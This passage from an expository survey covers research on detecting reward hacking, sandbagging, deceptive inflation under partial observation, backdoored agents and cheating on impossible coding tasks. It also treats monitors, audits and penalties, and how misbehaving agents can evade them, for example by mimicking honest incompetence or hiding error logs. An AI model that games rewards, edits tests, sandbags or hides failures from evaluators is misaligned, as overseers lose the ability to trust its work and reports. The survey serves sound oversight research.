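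Moya and colleagues also trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace digits in a sequence according to given rules. The checker tested only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint in which those two digits were right and the earlier ones were wrong, so the model could earn the reward by copying it. After training, the checker accepted 99.4% of the responses to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. The team had first fine-tuned the model on examples that included copied hints, so the experiment shows how training can amplify a shortcut the model has already learned, but not how often models learn one without such examples.

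### Knowledge from outside the record

These impossibility results apply to a monitor that has to be right under every labelling consistent with the checker, and most of those labellings are absurd. In the digit task, for example, under one of them, copying the wrong hint is correct and following the rules is an error. Anyone who has read the instructions can rule that labelling out. Ten different accepted responses can be labelled in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways, but only one fits the task if the instructions are clear.

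Even uncertain knowledge helps. Suppose an overseer knows that exactly one of the two responses is correct and thinks there is a 99% chance that it is A. If that estimate is sound, trusting A gives an average error of 1%. The worst-case error is still 100%, because A is always wrong under the other labelling. Moya and colleagues accept that a monitor may succeed on a particular task and that knowledge of the task can exclude the labellings on which their proofs rely. Monitors that read full trajectories can work well in experiments because they already have such knowledge, for example that a program shouldn't overwrite the tests that grade it. This knowledge helps less when the task is so difficult, or the trick so unfamiliar, that a reader can't tell whether the response is right.

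Audits add information by revealing the true label of an accepted response, for example through an expert check. Each audit rules out every labelling that disagrees with its result. Random audits are enough to detect that errors exist. A 95% chance of finding at least one error takes 59 independent audits if 5% of accepted responses are errors, and about 3,000 if only 0.1% are.

Identifying the errors is harder. If an overseer audits 250 out of 1,000 different accepted responses, the other 750 could still have any combination of labels. To infer those labels, the overseer has to assume that similar responses have similar labels. Training also relies on similarities between responses. All responses depend on the same parameters, so making one copied hint less likely tends to make others less likely too.

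Moya and colleagues use this in a method that adds a correction to each training update. The correction makes the errors that the audits found less likely, and they remove the part of it that would slow the rise in reward. In the digit task, the final model answered 97.2% of test prompts correctly when the team audited every accepted response, and 95.2% when they audited each one with a probability of one quarter. Their main theorem doesn't guarantee the second result, because it requires the audits to cover all the errors the model makes. The errors in this task probably had a lot in common, since the prompts all offered the same shortcut, and more varied errors might need more audits.

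Auditors can check some responses with higher probability than others. If an accepted response is audited with probability ρ, counting any error found in it 1/ρ times gives an estimate of the total number of errors that is correct on average. For example, 30 errors found with an audit probability of one quarter suggest about 120 in total. Moya and colleagues apply this weighting to the gradient of the error probability. They warn that small audit probabilities make the estimate noisy and that it doesn't cover responses with no chance of an audit. An overseer who never audits one kind of task therefore learns nothing from audits about errors on that task, unless they resemble errors found elsewhere.

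### Test data that the trained agent did not produce

An overseer might instead have perfect labels, but for the wrong responses. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, examine this problem in reward models, neural networks that learn from people's preferences to score a language model's responses. Reward models often favour long responses regardless of quality, and a developer might try to correct this by subtracting a penalty for length. The developer would usually check the correction by testing the reward model on an audit distribution, a fixed collection of prompts and responses.

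Lamparth and colleagues classify repairs by whether the true reward changes and whether any other spurious feature changes once a language model trains on the new reward. A feature is spurious if the true reward doesn't depend on it once the other features are known. In a successful repair, the true reward rises and the other spurious features stay the same. In a contaminated success, the true reward rises but another spurious feature changes. In bias substitution, another spurious feature changes and the true reward doesn't rise. In overcorrection, the true reward falls and the other spurious features stay the same.

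They prove that no score computed from the audit distribution alone can distinguish these four outcomes in general. This covers ranking accuracy, win rates and correlations with length, and it holds even if the tester knows the true reward of every response in the collection. The proof uses the formula for the policy that training would ideally reach:

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(R̃(x, y) / β)

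Here π_ref is the policy at the start of training, R̃ is the reward model's score, β sets how strongly training keeps the model near π_ref, and ∝ means "proportional to". The trained policy depends on π_ref, but a fixed collection of responses from other sources may contain no information about π_ref. The same repair can therefore pass the same tests and have different effects on different starting models.

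Lamparth and colleagues work through an example with three normally distributed features, which could be length, expressed confidence and quality. The true reward depends only on quality. The reward model gives length a weight of a and quality a weight of w. Removing the length term changes the trained policy's average confidence and average true reward by

change in confidence = −ρ · a / β

change in true reward = −σ · a · w / β

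where ρ is the covariance between length and confidence in the starting model's responses, and σ is the covariance between length and quality. With a, w and β all set to 1, these formulas can produce all four outcomes:

| Outcome | ρ | σ | Change in confidence | Change in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Contaminated success | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Bias substitution | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
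| Overcorrection | 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

In the bias substitution row, the starting model's longer responses are better and less confident. When training stops rewarding length, the model's responses become worse and more confident. The audit data come from a separate source, so they are the same in all four rows.

A second theorem shows that testers can tell the outcomes apart if they also have data from the trained policies. They need responses from a model trained on the original reward and from one trained on the repaired reward, along with the true reward and all the relevant features. The theorem follows almost directly from the definitions, because testers with all of this can measure the quantities that define each outcome. In practice, testers can measure only the features they think of, and Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that a clean result would rule out substitution only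 among those features. Their measure also compares averages, so it can miss a change that leaves the average the same.

They also produced bias substitution in a real language model by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with increasing length penalties, using four random seeds for each setting. From no penalty to the strongest one, the average response shortened from 204 to 170 tokens, and accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change. A tester who looked only at these two results would have called the repair a success. But average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Confidence and factual accuracy stayed at their original levels without the penalty, so the penalty was responsible. The team also surveyed 30 published works on reducing such biases, and none reported enough evidence to establish a successful repair.

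In Moya and colleagues' theorems, the monitor has access to everything the trained model does but has no independent labels, while in Lamparth and colleagues' theorems, the tester has the true rewards but none of the trained model's responses. An overseer needs true labels for responses the trained model produces, and audits during training provide them.

### Evaluators who see part of a trajectory

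Human judgments can supply such labels, but people often see only part of what an agent did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem mathematically for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of trajectories and the agent trains on a reward inferred from their choices. In the paper's model, the evaluator sees only observations, such as a log file, forms a belief about what happened, and tends to prefer the trajectory with the higher expected return under that belief. An agent trained on these choices learns to maximise how good its trajectories look to the evaluator (J_obs) instead of its true average return (J).

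One of their examples is an assistant that installs software and can hide its error messages. Suppose the return is −5 for a visible failure, −6 for a hidden failure, and 0 for not attempting the installation. An evaluator who sees an empty log thinks there is a 10% chance that the assistant hid a failure and a 90% chance that it never tried, and so estimates the return as 0.1 × (−6) = −0.6. Hiding a failure therefore raises the assistant's apparent return from −5 to −0.6 while lowering its true return from −5 to −6. Hiding improves the apparent return as long as the evaluator thinks the chance of a hidden failure is below 5/6.

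Lang and colleagues define two problems by comparing the trained policy with a truly optimal one. In deceptive inflation, evaluators overestimate the trained policy's trajectories more on average, which makes the policy look better. In overjustification, evaluators underestimate its trajectories less, but its true return is lower. For example, an assistant might prove that an installation worked by printing long logs that the user doesn't want.

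Their main theorem assumes that the same state always produces the same observation. It applies when the policy that looks best is not truly optimal and the truly optimal policy is not among those that look best. The trained policy must then show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. This follows from the identity

J_obs − J = average overestimation − average underestimation

The trained policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the truly optimal policy, so the left-hand side is larger for the trained policy. The trained policy must therefore have either a larger average overestimation or a smaller average underestimation.

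Deception in this sense does not require a plan to deceive, since training reinforces whatever evaluators prefer. The theorem doesn't predict how often the problem occurs. The problem disappears in the unrealistic case where the evaluator knows the agent's exact policy and how the environment works, because the evaluator could then calculate the policy's average return without watching it. The model also makes the optimistic assumption that evaluators choose more consistently than real people do.

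Developers could try to correct for what evaluators can't see. Lang and colleagues show that this sometimes works, but that several reward functions may fit the evaluator's choices even if the developer knows the evaluator's beliefs exactly. When an installation succeeds, for example, the log looks the same whether or not the assistant had switched off error messages. Developers can infer only an average value for the two kinds of success from the evaluator's choices, so one could be worth much more than the other. In four small simulations, standard training never found the optimal policy. Training that accounted for the evaluator's limited view found it in three, though the researchers attributed one of these successes to luck.

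An evaluator who reads only part of a complete log is still working from partial observations. Training on that evaluator's judgments then rewards the agent for keeping its failures out of the parts the evaluator reads.

### Mistakes and intent

Even an audit that proves an answer wrong doesn't show why the agent gave it. For example, two models might both answer that 17 × 23 is 381, when the correct answer is 391. One can't multiply reliably, while the other can but is deliberately scoring badly. Only the second is sandbagging, but their trajectories are identical, so a monitor with access only to the trajectory can't classify both models correctly. Whether a trajectory is deliberate misbehaviour depends on facts about the agent that produced it, including its knowledge and abilities.

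More answers from the same test may not help the overseer tell the models apart. If both models get 40% of the questions right and make the same kinds of error, their answers have the same distribution. The overseer needs a situation where they would behave differently, such as an informal session where a high score appears to have no consequences. If one model's score then rises to 90%, it had an ability that it didn't show on the test. This still doesn't prove intent, since the model may have misunderstood the test instructions. Exploration hacking raises the same difficulty, because it also involves an ability that the agent rarely shows.

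If a model writes in its chain of thought that it should fail a question to avoid further restrictions, and then fails it, most readers would call the failure deliberate. But a failure could still be deliberate when the chain of thought contains no such statement.

This makes it difficult to measure how often a monitor misses deliberate misbehaviour. A tester who wants to fool the monitor would start by removing any reasoning that reveals a plan. The remaining transcript might show only a security flaw that a careless programmer could also have written. If the monitor doesn't flag the flaw, the tester can't tell whether the monitor failed, because the transcript no longer contains evidence of intent. Monitors for concrete outcomes, such as copying a password to an outside server, are easier to test because the tester can check whether the outcome occurred.

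For some decisions, the overseer doesn't need to know the agent's intent. A program with a security flaw needs fixing whether or not the flaw was deliberate. Intent matters more for predicting what the agent will do next. A model that can't multiply will probably keep getting multiplication wrong, while one that is sandbagging may do well once the test is over.

Moya and colleagues' theorems don't rule out finding intent in a model's parameters. The true label of a response can depend on facts outside the model, such as the address on a parcel, but intent is presumably a property of the agent itself. The parameters may therefore contain evidence of intent even when the trajectories do not.

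## Experiments that use reward alone

Outside evaluators often have only an agent's scores, and they may have to decide from them whether a weak result reflects sandbagging or a strong one reflects reward hacking.

### A simulated safety evaluation

*Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (Dyer and colleagues, University of Oxford) models a safety evaluation as a game of 50 rounds. In each round the agent takes one of five actions, and the evaluator scores the outcome from 0 points (totally safe) to 90 (extremely dangerous). The agent is misaligned, and its goal is to maximise these points. The five actions average 78.4, 54.9, 53, 25 and 2.4 points.

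If the agent's running total reaches a danger threshold, the evaluator shuts it down and it forfeits all its points. If the total stays below the threshold for all 50 rounds, the agent gets a further T′ rounds without supervision, in which it always takes the most dangerous action. At any moment in the test, the value of its position is

expected change in points over the rest of the test + P(survival) · T′ · 78.4

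An optimal agent therefore sandbags when a milder action raises its chance of survival enough. With a threshold of 1,000 points, it takes the most dangerous action for roughly the first five to ten rounds and then mixes in milder ones. With a threshold of 200, it switches sooner and relies more on the mildest action.

The monitor receives only the sequence of scores. It uses the likelihood-ratio test to distinguish the optimal sandbagger from an incompetent agent that takes the mildest action in every round.

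The null hypothesis is that the agent is sandbagging, and the monitor rejects it only if the scores are strong enough evidence against it. The test's significance level is therefore the share of sandbagging agents that the monitor mistakes for incompetent ones. This suits a safety evaluator, who can limit that share to 5% by choosing a 5% significance level. Swapping the two hypotheses would not change the AUROC.

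Dyer and colleagues simulated 10,000 score sequences under each hypothesis, for several thresholds and values of T′:

| Danger threshold | Average per round | How well the test works |
|---|---|---|
| 500 points | 10 | almost perfectly, even with 10²⁰⁰ free rounds |
| 200 points | 4 | worse as the number of free rounds grows |
| 100 points | 2 | almost useless with 100 free rounds |

### Why the strictest threshold hides sandbagging

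All scores are multiples of 10, so an agent that survives a threshold of 100 has earned at most 90 points in the test, but a hundred free rounds are worth 7,840 points. Even a small gain in the chance of survival is worth more than extra test points, so the sandbagger almost always takes the mildest action, just as the incompetent agent does.

The one exception is that a sandbagger entering the last round with zero points can take the most dangerous action without risk, because no single round scores more than 90. This happens in 0.95⁴⁹, or about 8%, of runs. The total variation distance between the two kinds of score sequence is therefore about 0.08, and no monitor can exceed a balanced accuracy of about 54%. Dyer and colleagues also write that the test works reasonably well with 100 free rounds at both stricter thresholds, but for the threshold of 100 this calculation supports their less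 favourable statement.

A threshold of 500 lets the sandbagger score more points without risk. With three rounds left and fewer than 230 points, it can't reach 500 even if it scores 90 each time. An agent that has taken only the mildest action before then has about 113 points on average, so it can usually take the most dangerous action in at least the last three rounds without risk. However many free rounds it expects, it has no reason to hold back in those rounds, and the burst of high scores exposes it.

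The strict threshold also stops many harmless agents. The incompetent agent earns 120 points on average over 50 rounds, and the published probabilities imply that it reaches 100 in about 55% of runs. The evaluator would shut down more than half of the incompetent agents and about the same share of the sandbaggers, and could not tell the two apart.

The sandbagger's behaviour depends on what it believes about the threshold and the free rounds. Dyer and colleagues therefore suggest keeping agents unaware of how strict the test is and how long they might later act freely.

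### What honest incompetence looks like

The near-perfect result depends on both hypotheses being exactly right. A weak but honest agent that improved during the test might also score highly in the last few rounds, and the monitor would mistake it for a sandbagger. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* addresses this problem by letting the team that built the sandbagging models also build benign ones to provoke false alarms, so the detectors had to handle more than one kind of honest weakness.

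The assumed sandbagger also ignores the monitor, because the game has no penalty for failing the statistical test. An agent that knew about the monitor could take the mildest action in every round. With the lenient threshold, it would give up fewer than 500 test points to protect free rounds worth thousands, and its scores would have exactly the same distribution as the incompetent agent's. Dyer and colleagues acknowledge that advanced agents might sandbag in more sophisticated ways to avoid detection. Their result for the lenient threshold therefore applies to agents that ignore the monitor.

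On multiple-choice tests, guessing is a more natural model of honest ignorance. *Below-Chance Blindness* takes this idea from symptom validity tests in forensic neuropsychology. On 100 questions with four options each, a guesser gets 25 right on average and 15 or fewer only about 1% of the time. Someone who scores far below 25 probably knows many of the answers and is avoiding them, unless the questions exploit common misconceptions. But small language models told to underperform tended to favour certain answer positions instead of avoiding correct answers, and a more careful sandbagger could avoid detection by aiming for 25.

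An overseer can also learn what honest scores look like from other models. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, use a method from educational testing that requires the score on each question. They estimate the probability that a model gives the rewarded response as

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a measures how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. Suppose a model has θ = 1 and answers an easy question (b = −1) and a hard one (b = 2), both with a = 1.5. It passes the easy one with a probability of 95% and the hard one with a probability of 18%. The probability that it passes only the easy question is 78%, and the probability that it passes only the hard one is 0.9%. The total score is the same in both cases, but the second pattern is suspicious.

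The team tested this on a benchmark of harmful requests that rewards refusals. They told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, so the models were hiding unsafe behaviour rather than deliberately scoring low. The monitor compared each model's pattern of scores with those of 171 other models. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, it caught at least 80% of the cases in which a model became more cautious only on one category of harm or only when a trigger phrase appeared.

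The monitor largely missed models that became more cautious on every question, presumably because they resembled models that are always cautious. To catch these, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compare the ability estimated from a 40-question test with an earlier estimate for the same model, so an evaluator testing a model for the first time cannot use this method.

### High rewards for good and bad work

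Since reward hacking produces high rewards, an overseer might try flagging responses above some reward threshold. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, examined this range for the language model Llama-3.1-8B. They studied sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy), length bias (earning reward with longer answers) and code gaming (for example, hard-coding the outputs that a program's tests expect). Among responses with a reward above 0.85, they found:

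| Type of exploit | Genuine responses | Exploiting responses | Share exploiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 32 | 74 | 70% |
| Length bias | 10 | 109 | 92% |
| Code gaming | 2 | 303 | 99% |

In the code-gaming row, 99% of the responses flagged at a threshold of 0.85 would be exploits. This share depends on how often the model solves tasks honestly, so it does not show that the threshold works well. If the sample contained 303 genuine responses in this range instead of two, only half of the flagged responses would be exploits. The counts also leave out responses below 0.85, so we cannot calculate a detection rate or a false-alarm rate from them.

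Moving the threshold doesn't help much, because the rewards of genuine and exploiting responses overlap heavily above 0.85. Raising it misses the exploits that score below it and still flags the genuine responses above it, while lowering it catches more exploits but flags every genuine response in the high range. The overlap arises because training pushes the model towards whatever the reward model scores highly, so exploits reach the same scores as excellent honest work. If a checker gives only 0 or 1, the overlap is complete, because a correct program and one that special-cases the tests both get 1.

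Beigi and colleagues also compared 500 genuine responses with 500 exploiting ones, all with rewards above 0.85. The genuine responses had a higher average reward (0.91 against 0.89), so treating higher rewards as more suspicious would be slightly counterproductive. GPT-4, judging their text, gave average scores of 0.78 to genuine responses and 0.34 to exploits. A classifier that used the reward model's internal activations gave 0.89 to genuine responses and 0.21 to exploits. Because the researchers chose responses with similarly high rewards, this comparison shows how much other evidence adds when rewards are about equal, but not how informative reward is across its whole range.

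The reward curve during training was not a reliable sign of misbehaviour either. For sycophancy, measured reward and true performance rose together for a long time before diverging. For length bias, true performance peaked early and then fell while measured reward kept rising. For code gaming, measured reward accelerated sharply when the model discovered the exploit, and true performance fell below where it had been before reinforcement learning began. An overseer might notice that acceleration, but a legitimate breakthrough could cause one too. Jang and colleagues note that exploration hacking can produce a flat, capped or normal-looking curve.

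### Tasks that an honest agent cannot pass

Reward is much more informative when the overseer designs a task that only a misbehaving agent can pass. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) does this by altering programming tasks so that the tests contradict the written instructions. In the one-off version, a single test requires a wrong output, such as 3 where the instructions imply 2. In the conflicting version, the tests have two incompatible requirements for the same function.

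The researchers told agents to follow the instructions rather than the tests and not to modify the tests. They also gave the agents full access to the test files, which made cheating easy. An agent that passes the tests must have violated the instructions, for example by editing the tests or writing code that recognises them.

This reasoning fails if an altered task is still possible. The researchers altered the tests with a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, which sometimes made mistakes. For tasks from SWE-bench, which are based on real bugs in open-source software, they checked that neither the known correct fix nor the unchanged program passed. This removed 8.8% of the one-off alterations and 3.4% of the conflicting ones, and left 349 tasks in each version. They couldn't run the same check on 103 self-contained problems from LiveCodeBench, which has no standard solutions.

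GPT-5, the strongest model tested, passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only three of the 103 one-off LiveCodeBench tasks (2.9%). On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, its pass rate fell from 92% with loose instructions to 1% with strict ones, which told it to stop and explain any flawed tests. A pass on an impossible task is strong evidence that the model cheated on that attempt, but these rates are a poor guide to how often it would cheat elsewhere.

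The loosest prompt also asked the agent to "pass all tests", so a pass under that prompt is less clearly misbehaviour. When the researchers hid the tests, the pass rate on the SWE-bench tasks fell to nearly zero. Most of the remaining passes seemed to come from solutions that the agent had made general enough to handle unexpected tests. A pass therefore shows that the program doesn't meet the specification, but it doesn't always show that the agent set out to cheat. The score also misses agents that try to cheat and fail.

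On these tasks, the score detected cheating better than monitors that read the transcripts. The monitors, the language models Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, judged whether the agent had cheated in each passing attempt. They flagged 86–89% of the passes on LiveCodeBench tasks and 42–65% of those on SWE-bench tasks, while a rule that flags every pass catches them all. In one transcript, an agent said its code was needed for "backward compatibility", and the monitor accepted this excuse even though the code contradicted the task.

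The score is conclusive because the overseer already knows that the task is impossible. A transcript monitor with the same knowledge could also flag every pass, so this result doesn't show that a score contains more information than a transcript. On an ordinary benchmark, the overseer has no such knowledge. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) compared agents' actions and found that some agents were copying solutions from old versions of the code. One model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8% after the benchmark's maintainers closed the loophole.

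### Sudden falls in reward

An overseer who knows how much reward an agent normally earns can watch for a drop. *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg and Mannor, 2020) presents a test for such drops in trained agents with fixed policies. The test needs a set of rewards from normal episodes but no information about the agent's states or actions.

A simple test would compare average rewards, but this gives noisy steps the same weight as predictable ones. It also ignores correlations between steps, which lasted for hundreds of steps in a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah. Greenberg and Mannor instead calculate

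s = 1ᵀ Σ⁻¹ x

where x is the list of rewards, Σ is the matrix of their variances and covariances in normal episodes, and 1 is a list of ones. The monitor raises an alarm when s is unusually low. If the rewards are normally distributed and fall by the same amount at every step, no other test catches more at the same false-alarm rate.

For example, suppose an episode has two independent rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 3. The formula gives the first reward nine times the weight of the second. A test on the simple average needs about 2.8 times as many episodes as a test on this weighted average to detect a small equal fall in both rewards. Greenberg and Mannor used up to 10,000 normal episodes to estimate the variances and covariances, but they report that 300 gave reasonable results for HalfCheetah.

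These experiments tested the detection of falls in reward caused by changes to the environment, such as stronger gravity, rather than by deliberate misbehaviour. The same calculation could detect misbehaviour that lowers reward, but it would also flag a fall caused by a worn motor. It would miss an agent that earns its usual reward in a harmful way.

Security research gives an example of misbehaviour that does lower reward. *PolicyCleanse* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2022) studies backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker trains an agent to show after a particular trigger. The agents competed in simulated physical games, such as a race to opposite finish lines. A backdoored agent played normally until its opponent made a certain sequence of moves, and then started to lose.

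The cumulative reward of triggered agents fell clearly below that of normal agents only after about 40 steps, so the monitor waited 50 steps before checking the total. In a game between four-legged "ant" robots, it flagged a loss of reward that was extreme compared with 500 episodes against an inactive opponent. In the games between humanoid robots, it checked whether the agent had fallen over, so only the ant game tests a reward threshold.

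The overseer has to find the trigger. Guo and colleagues trained an opponent to minimize the suspect agent's reward, and repeated the search from many random starting conditions. For ant agents, a search from one starting condition had at least an 11.6% chance of finding a trigger. With many searches, the method correctly classified every agent in the main experiments, which used 50 backdoored and 50 benign agents for each game.

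It had more difficulty with backdoored agents that acted randomly or stood still when triggered, because these agents lost less often than agents the attacker had trained to fail quickly. The search would miss a backdoor that caused harm without reducing the agent's reward.

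## Experiments that compare state visitation with action choices

Some agents do harm without losing any reward, so an overseer has to examine their actions or the states they visit. An overseer with a reference policy can measure how much the agent's action choices differ from that policy's in the same states, or how much the two differ in how often they visit each state. Laidlaw and colleagues compared these measures in *Correlated Proxies* (revised March 2025). They used each measure as a penalty during training, so their main experiments test how well the penalties prevent reward hacking, not how accurately the measures detect it.

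### Five environments and three penalties

In each environment, the agent trains on a proxy reward and never receives the true reward. Three of the environments come from Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, who had also tested detectors based on action choices. One is the traffic simulator in which a car can raise the average speed by parking on the on-ramp. In another, the agent doses insulin for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The proxy reward is based on the cost of the insulin, and the true reward on the risk to the patient's health. In the third, the pandemic simulator, the agent sets the level of lockdown, and the proxy reward leaves out the political damage that some decisions cause.

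The reference policies for these three imitate a standard model of human driving, a conventional insulin controller, and a mix of hand-written and real government strategies, respectively.

The fourth environment is a small grid where a robot waters tomatoes. On one square, a sprinkler makes every tomato look watered, which earns a high proxy reward but no true reward. The researchers trained the reference policy on the true reward and then made it act at random 10% of the time, to leave room for improvement. In the fifth environment, a language model with 1.4 billion parameters writes responses to prompts. A small reward model supplies the proxy reward, and a much larger one stands in for the true reward.

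The agent maximises its proxy return minus λ times its distance from the reference policy, where λ sets the weight of the penalty. The action penalty compares the two policies' action probabilities in the states the agent visits. The state penalty compares their state occupancies, μ(s), and the state-action penalty compares μ(s, a). The main results measure distance with the χ² divergence, which for state-action occupancy is

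χ² = Σ [μ_π(s, a) − μ_ref(s, a)]² / μ_ref(s, a)

where π is the agent's policy and the sum covers all state-action pairs. The penalty uses the square root of this quantity. The researchers also tried the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.

The discriminator network that estimates the occupancy distances learns to tell the agent's steps from the reference policy's, and its ideal output is

log [μ_π(s, a) / μ_ref(s, a)]

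This is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio for a single step, so the training procedure contains a learned version of the Neyman-Pearson test. The agent loses reward on steps that are more typical of it than of the reference policy. In the glucose simulator, Laidlaw and colleagues found that the discriminator's output matched the exact ratio well. Each round of training used between 3,000 and 100,000 of the agent's steps, depending on the simulator, so an overseer using the same method might need a lot of data.

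The penalties can't be compared on the language model because it doesn't choose its prompts. Every policy visits the same states, so the action distance equals the state-action distance. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a similar result for the KL divergence when each token is a separate action. The occupancy penalty's advantage in the simulators therefore doesn't extend to ordinary language-model training.

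### How small changes in action choices add up

Suppose the delivery robot's reference policy never enters the stairwell, while the robot itself turns into it 1% of the time at every step. In an episode of 100 steps, the chance of at least one wrong turn is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%

The two robots make the same choice with the same probability at the top of the stairs, but their state visits are very different. The robot that can step straight back out spends about 1% of its time in the stairwell, while the robot that falls down the stairs and can't get up spends an average of 37% of the episode there.

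Large differences in action choices can also be harmless. If a robot presses "pass" at home where the reference policy presses "wait", the action distance is large even if neither button does anything there. In a version of the tomato grid that Laidlaw and colleagues use as an illustration, the hacking policy is closer to the reference policy in action choices than the best policy is, but the best policy is closer in occupancy.

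### What the occupancy theorem guarantees

Theorem 5.1 in *Correlated Proxies* gives a minimum for the agent's change in true reward. Let r be the correlation between the proxy reward R̃ and the true reward R over the states and actions that the reference policy visits, and let σ_R̃ and σ_R be their standard deviations there. For any policy π that visits only state-action pairs the reference policy also visits,

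[J(π, R) − J(π_ref, R)] / σ_R ≥ (1/r) · (g − √((1 − r²) · χ²))

where

g = [J(π, R̃) − J(π_ref, R̃)] / σ_R̃

is the agent's gain in proxy reward, measured in standard deviations. The agent's true reward must therefore rise if its proxy gain is large enough compared with its occupancy distance.

For example, let r = 0.6 and χ² = 0.25. The term subtracted from g is then 0.4. If the proxy gain is 0.45, the true reward rises by at least 0.08 standard deviations. If the proxy gain is 0.3, the lower bound on the change in true reward is −0.17, so the agent might be hacking. The proxy gain can't exceed √χ², which is 0.5 here, so the theorem guarantees an improvement only when the agent achieves more than 80% of the largest possible gain at that distance. For r = 0.3, the agent needs more than 95%.

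The proof rescales both rewards to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. Subtracting r times the true reward from the proxy leaves a remainder with variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, changing the occupancy can raise the mean of this remainder by at most √((1 − r²) · χ²). Any further gain in the proxy must come from a higher true reward. The same proof works for state occupancy if both rewards depend only on the state.

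Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, call the worst-case guarantee from this method weak. They consider every possible true reward with the given correlation and train the agent against the worst one. Their minimum for the rise in true reward, in the same units, is

r · g − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − g²)

For r = 0.6 and χ² = 0.25, the newer formula gives a minimum improvement of 0.10 instead of 0.08 when the proxy gain g is 0.45, and 0.30 instead of 0.17 when g is 0.5. But both minimums are above zero under exactly the same condition, g > √((1 − r²) · χ²), so the newer formula doesn't rule out reward hacking for any more policies.

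Neither formula covers an agent that does something the reference policy never does. Liu and colleagues point out that the correlation places no limit on how bad the true reward could be for such state-action pairs. Laidlaw and colleagues show that for every r between 0 and 1, there are environments where a better policy exists but their minimum never rises above zero.

Theorem A.5 shows that almost no penalty on action choices alone can give a similar guarantee. It covers any f-divergence, such as KL or χ², and any strictly increasing function of one. For each such penalty and each r, there is an environment where some policy beats the reference policy on proxy reward minus the penalty but earns less true reward.

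The proof uses a state that the agent can leave but never return to. The true reward is higher for staying in this state than for leaving it, and the proxy reverses this order. With γ = 0.99, the reference policy leaves with probability 1% per step and the hacking policy with probability 2%. If r = 0.5, the share of discounted time spent in this state falls from 12.5% to 8.3%, which lowers the true reward by 0.083 standard deviations and raises the proxy by the same amount. As γ approaches 1, the two leaving probabilities and the action distance shrink towards zero, but the loss of true reward hardly changes. Any penalty of this kind therefore becomes too small to prevent the loss if the horizon is long enough.

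### True rewards under the three penalties

The table gives the median true reward for each penalty over five training runs with the χ² divergence and the best weight tested. Higher is better. The glucose and traffic figures are in thousands. The other three columns come from the paper's first version, *Preventing Reward Hacking with Occupancy Measure Regularization*.

| Environment | No penalty | Reference policy | Action penalty | State penalty | State-action penalty | Trained on true reward |
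|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose | −599.0 | −72.6 | −74.8 | −54.3 | −47.5 | −43.4 |
| Gridworld | 2.35 | 5.86 | 6.24 | 9.07 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Pandemic | −29.57 | −12.26 | −12.29 | −10.68 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Traffic | −57.4 | −2.28 | −1.29 | −2.18 | −1.15 | −0.93 |

Without a penalty, the agents hacked the proxy reward in all four simulators. The action penalty prevented the worst hacking in the glucose and pandemic simulators, but the agents did no better than the reference policy. The two occupancy penalties did better than the action penalty in both of these simulators and in the gridworld.

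In traffic, however, the state penalty did worst, barely improving on the reference policy, while the action penalty came close to the best result. Neither penalty is better in every environment. With the KL divergence, the gap in traffic nearly closes, but the state penalty becomes less reliable. At one weight, its median was −1.34, with a standard deviation of 25.3 across the five runs. Four runs near −1.3 and one near −58 would produce that spread, so one run probably still hacked.

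The state-action penalty gave the best result in three simulators and the second-best in the pandemic simulator. Including actions didn't help there, possibly because a state-action penalty also penalizes harmless differences in action. Laidlaw and colleagues find that state penalties generally do better when the true reward depends mainly on the state, and they recommend trying both types of penalty.

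The researchers chose each weight using the true reward, which a real developer couldn't do. They therefore also tried a rule that doesn't need the true reward, which picks the weight at which the distance falls most compared with the next smaller weight. With this rule and the KL divergence, the action penalty scored −55.1 in traffic, −460 in glucose and −23.1 in pandemic, all far below the reference policy. The state-action penalty kept its result of −1.25 in traffic, but in glucose the rule chose a weight that lowered its result to −182, also well below the reference policy.

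### What the results imply about detection

These results are indirect evidence about monitors. In the glucose simulator, several weights on the occupancy distances produced an agent better than the reference policy, but no tested weight on the action distance did. This suggests that occupancy separates hacking from useful changes better than action choices do there.

But the table can't show a detection rate or a false-alarm rate. The penalty also changes the agent, because training steers it towards behaviour that earns proxy reward while keeping the distance small. A monitor that only observes the agent doesn't change it. An action penalty might also fail because it makes training harder, even if the action distance would have exposed a hacking agent.

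The revised paper doesn't measure detection accuracy, but the first version included a small test of it. Laidlaw and colleagues divided each training run into ten segments and counted the agent as hacking if it had more proxy reward and less true reward than the reference policy. They then calculated how well each KL distance separated hacking segments from the others:

| Environment | AUROC, action distance | AUROC, occupancy distance |
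|---|---|---|
| Glucose | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| Gridworld | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Pandemic | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| Traffic | 0.98 | 1.00 |

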